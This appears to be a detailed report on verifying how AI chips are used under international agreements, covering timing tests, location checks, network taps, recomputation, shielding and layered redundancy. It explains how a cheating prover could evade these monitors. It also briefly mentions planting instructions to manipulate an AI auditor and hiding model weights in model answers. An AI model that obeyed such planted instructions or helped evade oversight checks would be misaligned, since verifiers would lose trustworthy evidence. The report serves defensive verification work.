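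The test uses almost no extra power, far less than the puzzles, and hardly slows a model that fits beside the block. But a 60 GB block fills three quarters of an H100's memory, and the remaining 20 GB holds at most about 10 billion parameters at two bytes each. A chip doing a large permitted job could not take the test at that size, so the test suits chips that are supposed to be idle or running small models. A chip running a hidden job that fits in the free memory would still pass.

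The main experiments compared GPU memory only with the server's main memory, but a prover might also use a neighbouring GPU's memory. Links between GPUs can carry up to 900 GB per second, so transferring 10 GB takes about 11 milliseconds. The gap would then be only 8 milliseconds, which network variation could hide. A verifier could respond by filling and testing every GPU in the server at the same time, so that none has room for another's block.

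### What a correct answer leaves open

Monfared and colleagues present their results as statistical indicators, not as proof that a chip did particular work. They show the effect of competing models in graphs but set no alarm thresholds and report no error rates. They ran the hash and delay tests only on the T4 and the other two only on the H100. A regime could not yet estimate from these results how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest operator.

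A slow answer can have an innocent cause, such as a permitted job or a congested network. A fast answer shows only that some sufficiently fast hardware did the work, which might have been an identical GPU elsewhere. Monfared and colleagues accept this limitation in their threat model, but it matters more when the prover may own undeclared chips.

Suppose a verifier tests 100 of a prover's 10,000 accelerators at a time. The prover could answer all the tests with 100 spare accelerators and use the declared ones as it liked. If the verifier tests all 10,000 at once, the prover needs a spare for every declared accelerator that is busy with hidden work. It could have done much of that work on the spares, so it gains little from the deception unless the spares are scattered over many sites and poorly connected for training.

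Frequent tests also give the verifier information about permitted work, because answer times depend on what else the chip is doing. The prover could add random delays to hide this, but the delays would also weaken the tests.

### Rounding as a fingerprint of a GPU model

Monfared and colleagues propose a rounding-based fingerprint to prevent a prover from answering with a different kind of chip. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

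GPU models add numbers in different orders, partly because their matrix circuits differ. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the resulting tiny rounding differences build up over billions of operations, so that even a short question can produce different outputs on different systems. In Monfared and colleagues' scheme, the GPU runs a fixed calculation, hashes its rounding errors, and uses the result as a key to scramble the block for the memory test. A GPU with different rounding would derive a different key and return a wrong answer.

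A verifier could use the errors to identify only a group of similar GPUs, and would have to fix the software version to do so. Monfared and colleagues write that the errors uniquely characterise a GPU model, but in the paper they cite as evidence, *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), three models (the A40, RTX A6000 and RTX 3090 Ti) share a fingerprint, and the fingerprint changes with the software version.

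Rounding cannot identify an individual chip. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that different cards of the same model produced identical results down to the last bit. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA models, including the A100 and H100, so a prover could imitate a GPU's fingerprint without having the GPU. The prover could also compute the fingerprint once on the right GPU and copy it, because the calculation and its input are fixed. Predictable rounding is probably more useful for recomputing recorded work, where the verifier wants an exact match.

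### Location from signal delay

Timing can also help narrow down where a chip is. In a delay-based check, a trusted server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares this method with satellite positioning, which researchers have fooled with equipment costing about $200.

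Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most

*d* = 100*t* km

from the landmark. A chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is no more than 500 km away. It may be much closer, because internet routes are rarely direct and equipment along the way adds delay. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km.

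A prover can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is near a landmark, within a circle whose radius depends on the response time. This rules out a restricted location only if that location is outside the circle. Using several landmarks narrows the possible area to the overlap of their circles. IAPS recommends a hard time limit, so that a late reply counts as a failure to rule out a restricted location.

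Some methods estimate location more precisely by assuming typical internet speeds. The best have a median error below 10 km when landmarks are plentiful, but a prover with a faster private fibre line could make a chip appear closer than it is. Using the speed of light in fibre as the limit leaves less room for this. Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so a very cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum and allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. IAPS's rough experiments suggest that verifiers would then often fail to confirm the location of chips whose owners report it truthfully, perhaps more than half the time.

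This precision is useful for enforcing export controls, where the question is usually which country a chip is in, but it doesn't help a verifier distinguish between servers in the same building. Signals cross a room in well under a microsecond, and a chip takes far longer than that to sign a reply. The delay would therefore expose a GPU report relayed from another continent, but not one relayed from the next rack.

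Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that a basic version of the method has worked on H100s and that NVIDIA is developing its own, reportedly for Blackwell first. They estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The method works only once a chip is running and connected, so it would not detect diversion during shipping or storage.

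The US Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

### Why the location depends on a key

The delay puts an upper limit on how far away the device that replied can be. The scheme relies on a secret key inside a particular chip to show that the reply came from that chip. If a prover extracts the key, it can put the key in an ordinary computer near the landmark and move the chip anywhere. The computer will reply on time, with a valid signature from the approved chip's key.

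Scher and Thiergart call protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks. If the chip uses its attestation key for these checks, anyone who steals that key can defeat both attestation and the location check. The memory probes extracted keys from Intel processors, not from GPUs. However, Tee and Happel (2026) argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access and advanced laboratory equipment could potentially extract a GPU's key as well.

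Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical differences. GPUs of the same model round numbers identically, but small manufacturing variations affect their timing. In the test, many parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. A random number from the verifier changes the race each time. The verifier records a set of races for each chip before sale, then later repeats one the prover has not yet seen.

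Tee and Happel tested 24 H200s. Single runs identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%. They have not yet tested whether the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes another timing fingerprint that stayed almost unchanged on two Blackwell cards under heavy load. But the cards were different products, so the experiment does not show that the method can separate two cards of the same model.

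A prover could also fool a location check by speeding up the calculation. Each of Tee and Happel's runs takes about 2.9 seconds, far longer than the signal's journey. If a prover finished the calculation just 1% faster, it would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 km. It might also learn to simulate the chip. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that a prover cannot prepare for all of them.

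## What can monitored network links show?

A verifier can use power and timing tests to learn whether chips are busy, but not much about which model they are running. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a data link for the verifier, can provide evidence about the model without the verifier having to trust the chips. The verifier records everything that enters and leaves the chips, and later checks whether the declared work could have produced that record. A stolen attestation key doesn't help the prover, because the verifier checks the results instead of a signature.

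The most detailed plan is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper published in June 2026 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya assumes that the prover and verifier are rival states with highly capable hackers, that neither trusts the other's chips, and that the prover wants to stay undetected. Such a prover stops cheating once the risk of discovery outweighs the gain, so the verifier does not have to make cheating impossible.

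Much of the equipment already exists. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its Frankfurt exchange network.

### Where to place the taps

A tap records only the traffic on its own link, so the verifier draws a perimeter around a group of accelerators and taps every link that crosses it. Accelerators inside the perimeter can still exchange data with each other unobserved.

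| Perimeter | What the taps record | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Data the chip exchanges with other chips, mostly intermediate results | Calculations inside the chip |
| One server | Requests, answers and files, plus data exchanged with other servers | Exchanges among the server's own GPUs, often eight |
| A rack or group of racks | Requests, answers and files, plus data exchanged with other groups | Exchanges among up to several hundred accelerators |
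| The building | Requests, answers and files that pass between the data centre and the outside | All internal exchanges, including those of a large training run |

Smaller perimeters leave less room for hidden work but require more and faster taps. A link between GPUs can carry 900 GB per second, 72 times as much as the 100-gigabit links typical at the edge of a data centre. Its traffic is also harder to interpret, because it consists of intermediate numbers instead of text. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the widest perimeter, between a data centre and the outside world, would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre upfront.

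For inference, a pod (a group of racks with a few hundred accelerators) is a good compromise. A pod can run a whole model by itself, so the fast exchanges stay inside and mainly requests, answers and files cross the perimeter. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that serving customers from a pod takes only a few gigabits per second.

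Large training runs don't fit in a pod, so the verifier would have to either draw the perimeter around the whole training cluster or tap the fast internal links, probably by sampling their traffic. Engineers are still testing whether passive taps work reliably at those speeds.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) place their taps at the edge of the building. The taps are meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving unnoticed, though they acknowledge that this does not directly prevent the work itself. Traffic usually arrives encrypted, so they put the taps just behind the point where the data centre decrypts it. If the traffic stays encrypted further inside, the prover has to keep the keys so that it can decrypt the recording later.

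### From recorded traffic to a verdict

The protocol relies on cryptographic commitments. For a piece of traffic *d*, the tap computes the hash

*h* = H(*d*)

and sends it to the verifier. The verifier can't work out *d* from *h*, and the prover can't find different traffic with the same hash. The prover has therefore committed to a record that the verifier has not seen. In Cankaya's design, the full sequence runs as follows.

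1. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets and hashes each group. Its circuits have one fixed function and do not interpret the contents.
2. The hashes travel over an optical fibre to both parties, who store them and note when they arrived.
3. The prover keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes at random.
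5. The prover loads the matching traffic into an isolated evaluation facility in its own data centre.
6. Computers there hash the traffic again to confirm that it is the original, then reassemble the requests and answers.
7. They rerun the declared model on the recorded requests and compare the results with the recorded answers.
8. They check the job against the agreed rules, compare their verdicts and release the result to both parties.

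Suppose a prover answers a request with a secret model but declares an approved one. If the verifier samples that request, the approved model will almost certainly produce a different answer. The prover can't replace the recorded answer with one the approved model would produce, because the new answer would not match the hash.

Random sampling keeps the amount of checking manageable. According to Cankaya, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. For a large model and requests of average length, these checks would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed for two trillion tokens a day. But a prover that misreports less than 0.1% could still hide many requests, since 0.1% would be 17 million requests a day if a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles 17 billion, as Cankaya assumes.

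The prover also has to store a lot of data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues assume each token leaves in a packet of about 200 bytes. At 2,000 tokens per second per GPU, the same fleet would send about 7 petabytes a day. The team still expects storage to be a negligible part of a data centre's cost.

The prover fails the check outright if it cannot produce the sampled traffic or if the traffic does not match its hash. A different answer in step 7 is more ambiguous, because a technical fault or an error in the prover's records could also cause it. Disagreement between the evaluation computers also leads to an investigation, and nothing leaves the facility in the meantime. Cankaya argues that the parties need to measure typical error rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches. Otherwise, a cheating prover could blame every mismatch on a malfunction, or ordinary malfunctions could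 wreck the agreement. The paper does not specify the investigation procedure.

### How the prover keeps its secrets

A prover would be letting a rival install a tap on links that carry its customers' data and perhaps its model weights, so it needs to be sure that the tap sends only hashes.

The design relies on passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two outgoing fibres. They contain no electronics, so both parties can inspect them. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own recording and compares them.

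The verifier's tap might still leak information through the exact timing of its signals, so the prover receives the hashes with its own equipment and sends them on at a fixed or random pace. Another splitter returns a copy to the verifier's side, which checks that the prover has not changed the hashes.

Some parts of ordinary network traffic have to be random for security reasons, and whoever chooses the random values could use them to carry a message. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a coin-flip protocol. The prover picks a value *a* and the verifier picks *b*. Both commit to their choices before revealing them, and a gateway device uses

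*r* = *a* ⊕ *b*,

which combines the two values bit by bit. If either party chose at random, *r* is random too, so neither can control it.

The evaluation facility needs stricter protection because it handles unencrypted data. Cankaya recommends at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and nothing leaves until their outputs agree. For the heavy computing, each party can use ordinary, untrusted AI chips controlled by a small, simple device that it trusts. This device gives the chips the recorded inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so compromised chips cannot copy it.

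There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where researchers have built systems that analyse radiation from a warhead behind a barrier and show inspectors only whether it passed. But in three decades of trying to build electronics that both sides trust, researchers have succeeded only with very simple devices. Cankaya therefore has each party trust its own equipment and compare the results.

The verifier's computers could still leak information by failing on purpose, and each failure could convey one bit. The parties would therefore have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. The facility might need only three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

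None of this equipment has had a full trial. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues ran a software simulation of their gateway at about 39 megabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits per second, but they are designed for settings where one party can trust them.

### Proofs that need no evaluation facility

Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace the evaluation facility. They let a prover show that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs, so the verifier's computers never handle the prover's data. But these proofs are still too slow to generate. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

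Sampling makes this less prohibitive. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of a 200,000-GPU fleet, could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. This estimate is probably optimistic, because requests average about 6,000 tokens in usage data Cankaya cites elsewhere, and larger models need longer proofs. The proofs also use whole numbers, and the problem of reproducing a GPU's rounding inside them is unsolved. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, researchers have been closing the speed gap over the past two years.

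### Why two honest runs can differ

Recomputation is complicated because a model can give different answers to the same request. Small rounding differences can change which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and produced 80 different answers.

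The main reason is batching. A GPU processes several requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Cankaya found that the results become identical, bit for bit, if the verifier knows:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights and their number format
- how the prover divided the model among GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while a model is serving users, and recording it takes one number per step. Cankaya found one exception, which occurred only in certain programs for compressed models. In those programs, parallel processes add to the same total in whatever order they finish, and that order varies from run to run.

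A verifier without the same GPUs could use Cankaya's program, which runs on ordinary processors. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from one part of a model. The program has reproduced only one small model, with 4 billion parameters, and covers only inference. Training software uses additions whose results depend on their order more often than inference software does, although deterministic alternatives exist.

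Developers can also prevent other requests in the batch from affecting the answer. *BlockLock* (2026) does this by keeping the layout of each calculation fixed, which works as long as the hardware and software stay the same. An earlier, similar method reduced throughput by about 20%, but the AI company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead with its own version.

If the answers do not depend on the batch size, a verifier cannot use them to detect undeclared requests that the GPU processed at the same time. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on the batch size, so that the verifier can check the batch size from the answers.

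### Error rates in recomputation experiments

If exact reproduction is impractical, the verifier can tolerate small differences and look for suspicious patterns. Karvonen and colleagues make the prover and verifier use the same random seed, a starting value that determines all the later "random" choices. For each possible token *i*, the model computes a score *ℓᵢ*. The software adds a random number *gᵢ*, scaled by a setting *T* called the temperature, and chooses the token with the largest value of

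*ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*.

The verifier repeats this calculation. If it gets a different token, it measures how far the value of the prover's token falls below the highest value. A rounding error usually changes the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied, so a large gap is suspicious.

More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The team then tested whether the method could detect a provider that secretly used a cheaper version of the model with weights rounded to four bits. After 300 tokens, the method distinguished the two versions with a score above 0.999 at a false-alarm rate of 1%, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

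Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. A lower-precision format for the model's working memory generally took 1,000 to 5,000. With one 30-billion-parameter model, a verifier using the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 if it had to allow for different GPU types. With matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested compressed samples of the model's internal values and could detect the four-bit version after only two tokens. But the provider has to supply these samples, and they do not prove that the model wrote the text. A provider could write any text, run the model over it and submit matching samples.

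Recomputation can also help detect data hidden in a model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this and tests it on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues report that, for one 30-billion-parameter model, the method reduced the amount of hidden data that could leave unnoticed to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum.

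*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) studies how to control false alarms when monitoring continues indefinitely. In honest runs of four models, only 0.4 to 1.75% of tokens differed, but 41 to 87% of complete answers contained at least one difference. A verifier that treated every difference as cheating would therefore often accuse honest provers.

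Their monitor accumulates evidence instead. It starts with a value of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above a certain size and 0 if it does not, *q* is an upper estimate of how often this happens in honest answers, and *λ* controls the size of the step. The monitor raises an alarm when the value reaches 200.

Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 2. Each answer with a large mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and each answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. In honest traffic, the average factor is at most 1. If 30% of answers contain large mismatches, the evidence typically reaches 200 after about 35 answers. The full monitor averages seven such evidence values, calculated for different mismatch sizes. If the traffic resembles the sample used for calibration, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm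 is at most 1%.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. Within 250 answers, it detected between none and all of the simulated leaks, depending on the model and the attack. For comparison, the team used Rinberg and colleagues' rule as an immediate alarm, which went off in at least 98% of honest streams. This was only one way to use the rule, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time.

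These experiments support exact recomputation much more strongly than they support statistical checks. If honest runs match bit for bit, any difference needs an explanation, and a patient prover can't hide small changes among normal errors.

### Which claims the records can test

Recomputation can identify which model produced an answer, whereas power readings cannot identify a new model. A verifier could use it to enforce a rule that companies deploy only approved models. Recomputation could also distinguish training from inference, because running a fixed model does not reproduce the updated weights from training.

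Rules about how people use AI are harder to check. The evaluation facility would have to judge, for example, whether a conversation amounts to a fraud campaign, and AI systems would probably do most of the reading because there would be so many records. One proposed protocol allows an AI auditor to return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much it can reveal. A prover might try to manipulate the auditor by planting instructions in the text. But the verifier can recheck old records with better software, so the prover would also have to fool future auditors.

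*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, proposes a less intrusive test. It defines a property that inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have, so a verifier could rule out frontier training by checking for it, without learning confidential details.

Recomputing a job shows that the declared work explains the recorded traffic, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, Cankaya suggests comparing the verified jobs with the hardware's total capacity, as Baker and colleagues propose for workload certificates, but counting memory as well as computing time. Real links also carry logins, file transfers and maintenance data, and it is not yet clear how much of this traffic a verifier could explain by recomputation.

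### A limit on unmonitored paths

Taps are of little use if data can travel around them. Sealing a data centre completely would be extremely expensive, so MIRI proposes limiting unmonitored transmission to a few kilobits per second. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate *C* at which any signal can carry information:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *B* is the width of the frequency band, *S* is the strength of the signal and *N* is the strength of the noise. To hold a band of 1 GHz to 1 kbit/s, the verifier needs

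1,000 = 10⁹ × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*S*/*N* = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷.

In decibels, this is 10 × log₁₀(6.9 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ −62 dB. The noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

The verifier can weaken the signal with shielding and add noise. Sensors and inspections also help, because a prover has to keep the signal weak to stay undetected. These reductions add in decibels, so if shielding weakens a signal by 40 dB, the other measures have to supply the remaining 22 dB. Some existing enclosures reduce radio signals by 100 dB. Matching this around AI racks would be difficult, because power, cooling and optical fibres all need openings.

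At 5 kbit/s, a model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each would take

70 × 10⁹ × 8 / 5,000 = 1.12 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about 3.5 years, to move. By then, the model would probably be obsolete. Smaller files would get through much sooner:

| Data | Size | Time at 5 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 70 GB | 3.5 years |
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 1 GB | 19 days |
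| Small update to an existing model | 100 MB | 2 days |
| Text or program code | 1 MB | 27 minutes |

The limit also applies to each perimeter separately. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need about 18 pods the size of the one in MIRI's example. If each pod held a copy of the large model and sent a different part of it at 5 kbit/s, together they would send the whole model in about 72 days. A verifier should therefore set the limit for the whole site and divide it among the pods.

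The theorem is reliable, but the verifier also has to know every physical path a signal could take. MIRI's study lists these paths, and the list is meant to be complete. MIRI acknowledges that this is a strong claim and invites criticism.

Shielding does not stop data from leaving in permitted answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that a fleet of 200,000 GPUs could leak up to 40 Mbit/s this way if the verifier relies on statistical recomputation. This worst case is 8,000 times the 5 kbit/s in the example above, so expensive shielding makes sense only if the verifier first makes recomputation much more exact.

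### Why memory wiping is added

A slow transfer succeeds only if the data remain until it is complete. The verifier can prevent this by regularly overwriting all the accelerators' memory with random data and using a timed memory test to confirm that nothing else is left. The prover then reloads its declared model through the monitored links.

The most that can leave between two wipes is the leakage rate multiplied by the interval. At 5 kbit/s with daily wipes, this is

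5,000 × 86,400 = 432 million bits,

or 54 MB, less than a thousandth of the 70-billion-parameter model. Even 18 pods together could send only about 1 GB. But 54 MB is still enough for a great deal of text or code, so wiping protects against the loss of large models much better than against the loss of small secrets.

More frequent wipes would reduce the amount further. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping every few minutes, which would erase new versions of a model before the prover could finish uploading them. This looks unrealistic with current methods. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and that wiping its built-in drives would take hours. A half-hour wipe every day would take up about 2% of the computing time. Wiping also fails if the prover keeps a copy on a hidden drive, so inspectors have to look for undeclared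 storage.

### What shielding would cost

MIRI estimates the parts for one pod of eight racks at $35,000 to $150,000. At $4 million per rack, this is about 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the hardware. For the 18 pods in the example, the parts would cost $630,000 to $2.7 million.

The estimate comes from three weeks of desk research, and nobody has built or tested a prototype. Power filters are probably the largest item, but the study could not determine what they would cost in mass production. The estimate also excludes the cost of guards and the most thorough inspections. Taking apart ten racks could disable or destroy $40 million worth of hardware, about 15 times the highest estimate for shielding the whole cluster.

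## How can a regime keep working when one enclave is broken?

Power meters, timed challenges and network taps can each expose some of the false claims that a forged attestation report could support. A regime that uses several of them can keep working when an enclave is broken, but only if the break does not also disable the other checks.

### When a second signal is independent

Two checks are independent for a given violation if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely. If they miss the violation with probabilities *m*₁ and *m*₂, the chance that both miss it is

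*m*₁ × *m*₂.

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several supposedly separate checks at once. If such a failure is possible, this product is too optimistic.

To judge whether its checks are independent, a verifier can trace each signal from the sensor to the verdict and look for shared parts. It can hardly measure independence directly, because it would have to observe many violations and count how often the checks failed together.

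| Signal | Who owns the sensor | Who carries the data | Whose key signs it | A single event that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Prover | Prover's host | The chip's attestation key | Theft of that key |
| Chip telemetry | Prover | Prover's host | Nobody's today; a key in the chip in proposed designs | Control of the host, or theft of the key |
| Verifier's power meter | Verifier | Verifier, if it has its own line | Verifier's | Tampering with the meter, or a corrupted reference recording |
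| Timed challenge | Verifier owns the clock, prover owns the chip | Prover's network | None needed | A spare accelerator that answers instead |
| Network tap | Verifier | Prover's equipment forwards the hashes, and the verifier checks them | The tap's | A data path around the tap |
| Inspection | Inspectors | Inspectors | None needed | Advance warning, or a corrupt team |

Attestation and chip telemetry share nearly all their points of failure. If the chip signs its telemetry with the attestation key, the verifier should count the two as one check. The same applies to a location check that uses this key.

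The checks can also share parts in the analysis, which the table does not show. Suppose the verifier trains its power classifier on jobs that attestation has labelled as inference. If some of those jobs are really training and their labels are forged, the classifier learns to mistake training for inference. One stolen attestation key then defeats both checks, even though the verifier owns the meter, the cable and the signing key. This is another reason for the verifier's own staff to witness the reference recordings.

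### The nuclear inspectors' rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses seals and cameras to make sure that nobody moves nuclear material between inspections, has a rule for this problem. Its 2001 safeguards glossary distinguishes a backup, a second device similar to the first, from a dual system. In a dual system, two devices cover each plausible way of diverting the material, and they "are functionally independent and are not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". The glossary's examples are two different types of seal, or seals combined with surveillance. Two identical cameras in the same room would not qualify, because neither could record a usable image if the lights failed.

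The current edition, IAEA (2022), no longer states this definition, but it still says that inspectors normally use dual measures where nuclear material is difficult to verify. The glossary has no legal status, so the rule describes the agency's practice and does not bind states.

By this standard, attestation reports from two chips of the same design are a backup. Attestation combined with a verifier's own power meter comes close to a dual system for checking that a chip is not training a model. It is not a dual system for checking that nobody is using an approved model for fraud, which a meter cannot detect.

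The 2001 glossary also requires both devices to have worked as specified before inspectors accept the result of a dual system. A verifier should likewise treat a gap in the meter's data as a failed check, even if the attestation reports for that period show no problems.

### Three checks and one common cause

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that three checks miss a certain violation 10%, 20% and 20% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

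0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that one cause defeats all three, such as a flaw in software that they share. In the other 95% of cases, the checks fail independently as before. The chance that all three miss the violation becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.004 ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%.

This is about thirteen times higher, and the common cause accounts for nearly all of it. The next table compares ways to improve the system.

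| Change | Chance that every check misses |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4% |
| Halve the miss rate of all three checks | 5.0% |
| Add a fourth check that misses 20% and shares the common cause | 5.1% |
| Halve the chance of the common cause | 2.9% |
| Add a fourth check that misses 50% but does not share the common cause | 2.7% |
| Add a fourth check that misses 20% and does not share the common cause | 1.1% |

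Adding a mediocre check that shares nothing with the others therefore helps much more than improving good ones. A regime that already has three reasonable checks should next spend money on finding and removing whatever they have in common, such as a supplier, software library, installation team or key.

The 5% is also better understood as the verifier's estimate of the chance that the prover has found a common cause of failure, rather than as the failure rate of an ordinary machine part. A prover searches for such causes, and Cankaya points out that it can secretly rehearse attacks on a copy of the monitoring system.

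### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues apply redundancy to a whole regime. They define a layer as a set of similar mechanisms that together cover all the claims a verifier has to establish, so that one complete layer could verify compliance by itself. They describe six layers and call them largely independent.

| Layer | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
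| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they run | Most direct view of the computation | Severe security problems; replacing flawed chips is costly |
| Network taps | Outside devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Works with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters help estimate the total computing done, and trusted chips rerun samples of declared work | Works with existing chips | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
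| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and almost ready to use | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence by their own means | May work without the prover's cooperation | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

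Taps and meters on declared chips cannot find hidden clusters, so each layer needs its own way of finding them. For the two layers that use outside devices, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, or enclosing servers in tamper-proof boxes that block forbidden work.

The six layers are not fully independent. Whistleblower programmes and interviews draw on the same employees, so a government that intimidates those employees weakens both. Taps and meters could share an installer or the trusted computers that analyse their data. All three technical layers rely partly on physical security at the data centre. A cautious verifier might therefore count the six layers as roughly three sources of evidence: the chips, outside devices and people.

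The multiplication above leaves out that an attack on a technical layer can raise the chance of someone reporting the violation. To defeat such a layer, a prover needs staff who can find a flaw, open servers or alter a chip's design, and each of them could become a whistleblower.

### A leaked key and a hidden training run

Suppose a prover has 10,000 accelerators and declares that 4,000 of them, in 500 servers, are answering customers' requests. It has extracted those servers' attestation keys and uses them to sign certificates for inference that never took place, while the 4,000 accelerators train a forbidden model.

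The forged attestation reports pass every check, and the declared chip-hours add up correctly. The chips' telemetry also looks normal, because the prover controls the host and can substitute readings from a real inference job.

The verifier's power meters would probably show the rhythm of training, which would contradict both the certificates and the substituted telemetry. A well-designed disguise might hide the rhythm for a while, but it would slow the training.

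A timed memory challenge would help if the prover has declared a small model that leaves most of each chip's memory free, because a chip secretly training a large model should then answer too slowly. If the declared model fills the memory, the verifier has no room for the test.

The clearest contradiction would appear in the network traffic. At 2,000 tokens per second per accelerator, the declared work should produce 8 million tokens per second. At 200 bytes of traffic per token, taps around those servers should record about 1.6 GB of answers every second. If the chips are training instead, that traffic will be missing. The prover could send filler text, but it would not match the approved model's output when the verifier reran a sample. Computing real answers would use the capacity the prover is trying to hide. Replaying old answers might work unless the verifier searches the records for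 repeats.

Inspectors might find broken seals on the 500 servers, and some of the staff who opened them might talk.

Other violations would leave the evidence looking consistent even with all these checks in place:

- The prover replaces a permitted training run with a forbidden one of the same size, which power readings can hardly expose. Taps at the edge of the building record little of either run, so the verifier would have to recompute parts of the training or tap the links inside the cluster.
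- The prover runs an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Every measurement matches, and so does the recomputed answer, so only the content of the conversation could reveal the violation.
- The hidden work is small enough to fit within the meters' margin of error.
- The work takes place on undeclared chips, which have no meters or taps.

### What to do after a break

When the verifier learns that a key has leaked, it should first revoke that key. It can stop accepting the 500 keys immediately, without waiting for the chip maker to update its own list. But if the attack works on every server of the same type, the verifier cannot know which other keys have leaked. It may have to reject all attestation from that type of server and rely on meters, taps and inspections in the meantime. Attestation can resume once inspectors have watched the machines receive new keys and have sealed the machines.

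Revocation only stops new forgeries, so the verifier also has to treat past reports as unproven. The IAEA has a similar rule for its own instruments. If a component critical to an instrument's security has been compromised, the agency cannot authenticate the instrument's data or use them to draw conclusions.

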